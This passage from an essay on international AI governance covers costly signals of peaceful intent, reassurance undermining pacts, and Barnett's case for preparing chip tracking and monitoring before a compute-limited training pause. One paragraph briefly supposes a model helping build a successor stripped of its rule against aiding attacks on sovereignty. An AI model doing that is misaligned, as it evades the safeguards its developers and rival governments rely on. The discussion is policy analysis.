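An aggressive state would make the same promise as a peaceful one. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a peaceful state and 100 to an aggressive one, which plans to dominate its rivals later. If a state can show goodwill only by spending 30 now, only the aggressive state will do so. A deposit that the state loses if it attacks would work better. If the deposit is 120, the peaceful state risks nothing, while the aggressive one would lose more than it gained. But the gains from dominance could exceed any deposit, and an all-powerful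 state might take the money back. Governments also change, so a sincere promise today is little evidence of who will hold power later.

Patell and Guest also consider AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. A developer could write this rule into the document that sets out how its model should behave. Rivals would have to confirm that the rule worked, that nobody had removed it through training, that no secret model lacked it and that the model would not help build a successor without it. Researchers cannot yet guarantee any of this. Partial assurance may still help, because rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible at all and may need only a little more confidence to avoid war.

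Promises not to abuse a lead can weaken a pact like Gan's. A country that discovers cheating resumes racing because racing is worth 1 to it and waiting only 0.6. If it trusted the cheater not to abuse its lead, waiting might be worth 1.1, and it would not respond to the cheating. Reassurance therefore weakens the threat that holds the pact together unless the gain from breaking away also shrinks.

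### Obstacles that grow before a pause begins

Governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they are still deciding whether to do so. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, considers a pact that bans training above a set amount of computation. It would be easiest to enforce while a dangerous model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and most chips sit in a few large data centres. Several trends threaten this:

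- **Spreading chips.** Smuggling and legal sales put more chips where nobody tracks them.
- **Training across many sites.** Better methods could let a country combine small groups of chips that inspectors ignore.
- **Better algorithms.** Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate and about 28 at the faster one.
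- **Dangerous models that already exist.** A model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Its owner cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, because the files are easy to duplicate.

Cooperation could slow some of these trends if governments agreed to track chips and limit certain research, but it could do little about a dangerous model that had already spread. Barnett judges that the development of such a model and progress in algorithms are almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can change its position. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a file, so this precedent is better evidence that governments could agree to inspections than that the inspections would work.

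This is a reason to prepare the technical side of a pact before governments are willing to sign one. Barnett recommends registering AI chips, keeping chip production in few places and developing monitoring tools now. These steps would impose costs on chip buyers even if no pause followed, but governments could not easily recover lost chips or build reliable tools during a crisis. The United States and China could also start telling each other where their large data centres are and what their systems can do. This would give inspectors a starting point and show each government how much the other was willing to reveal.
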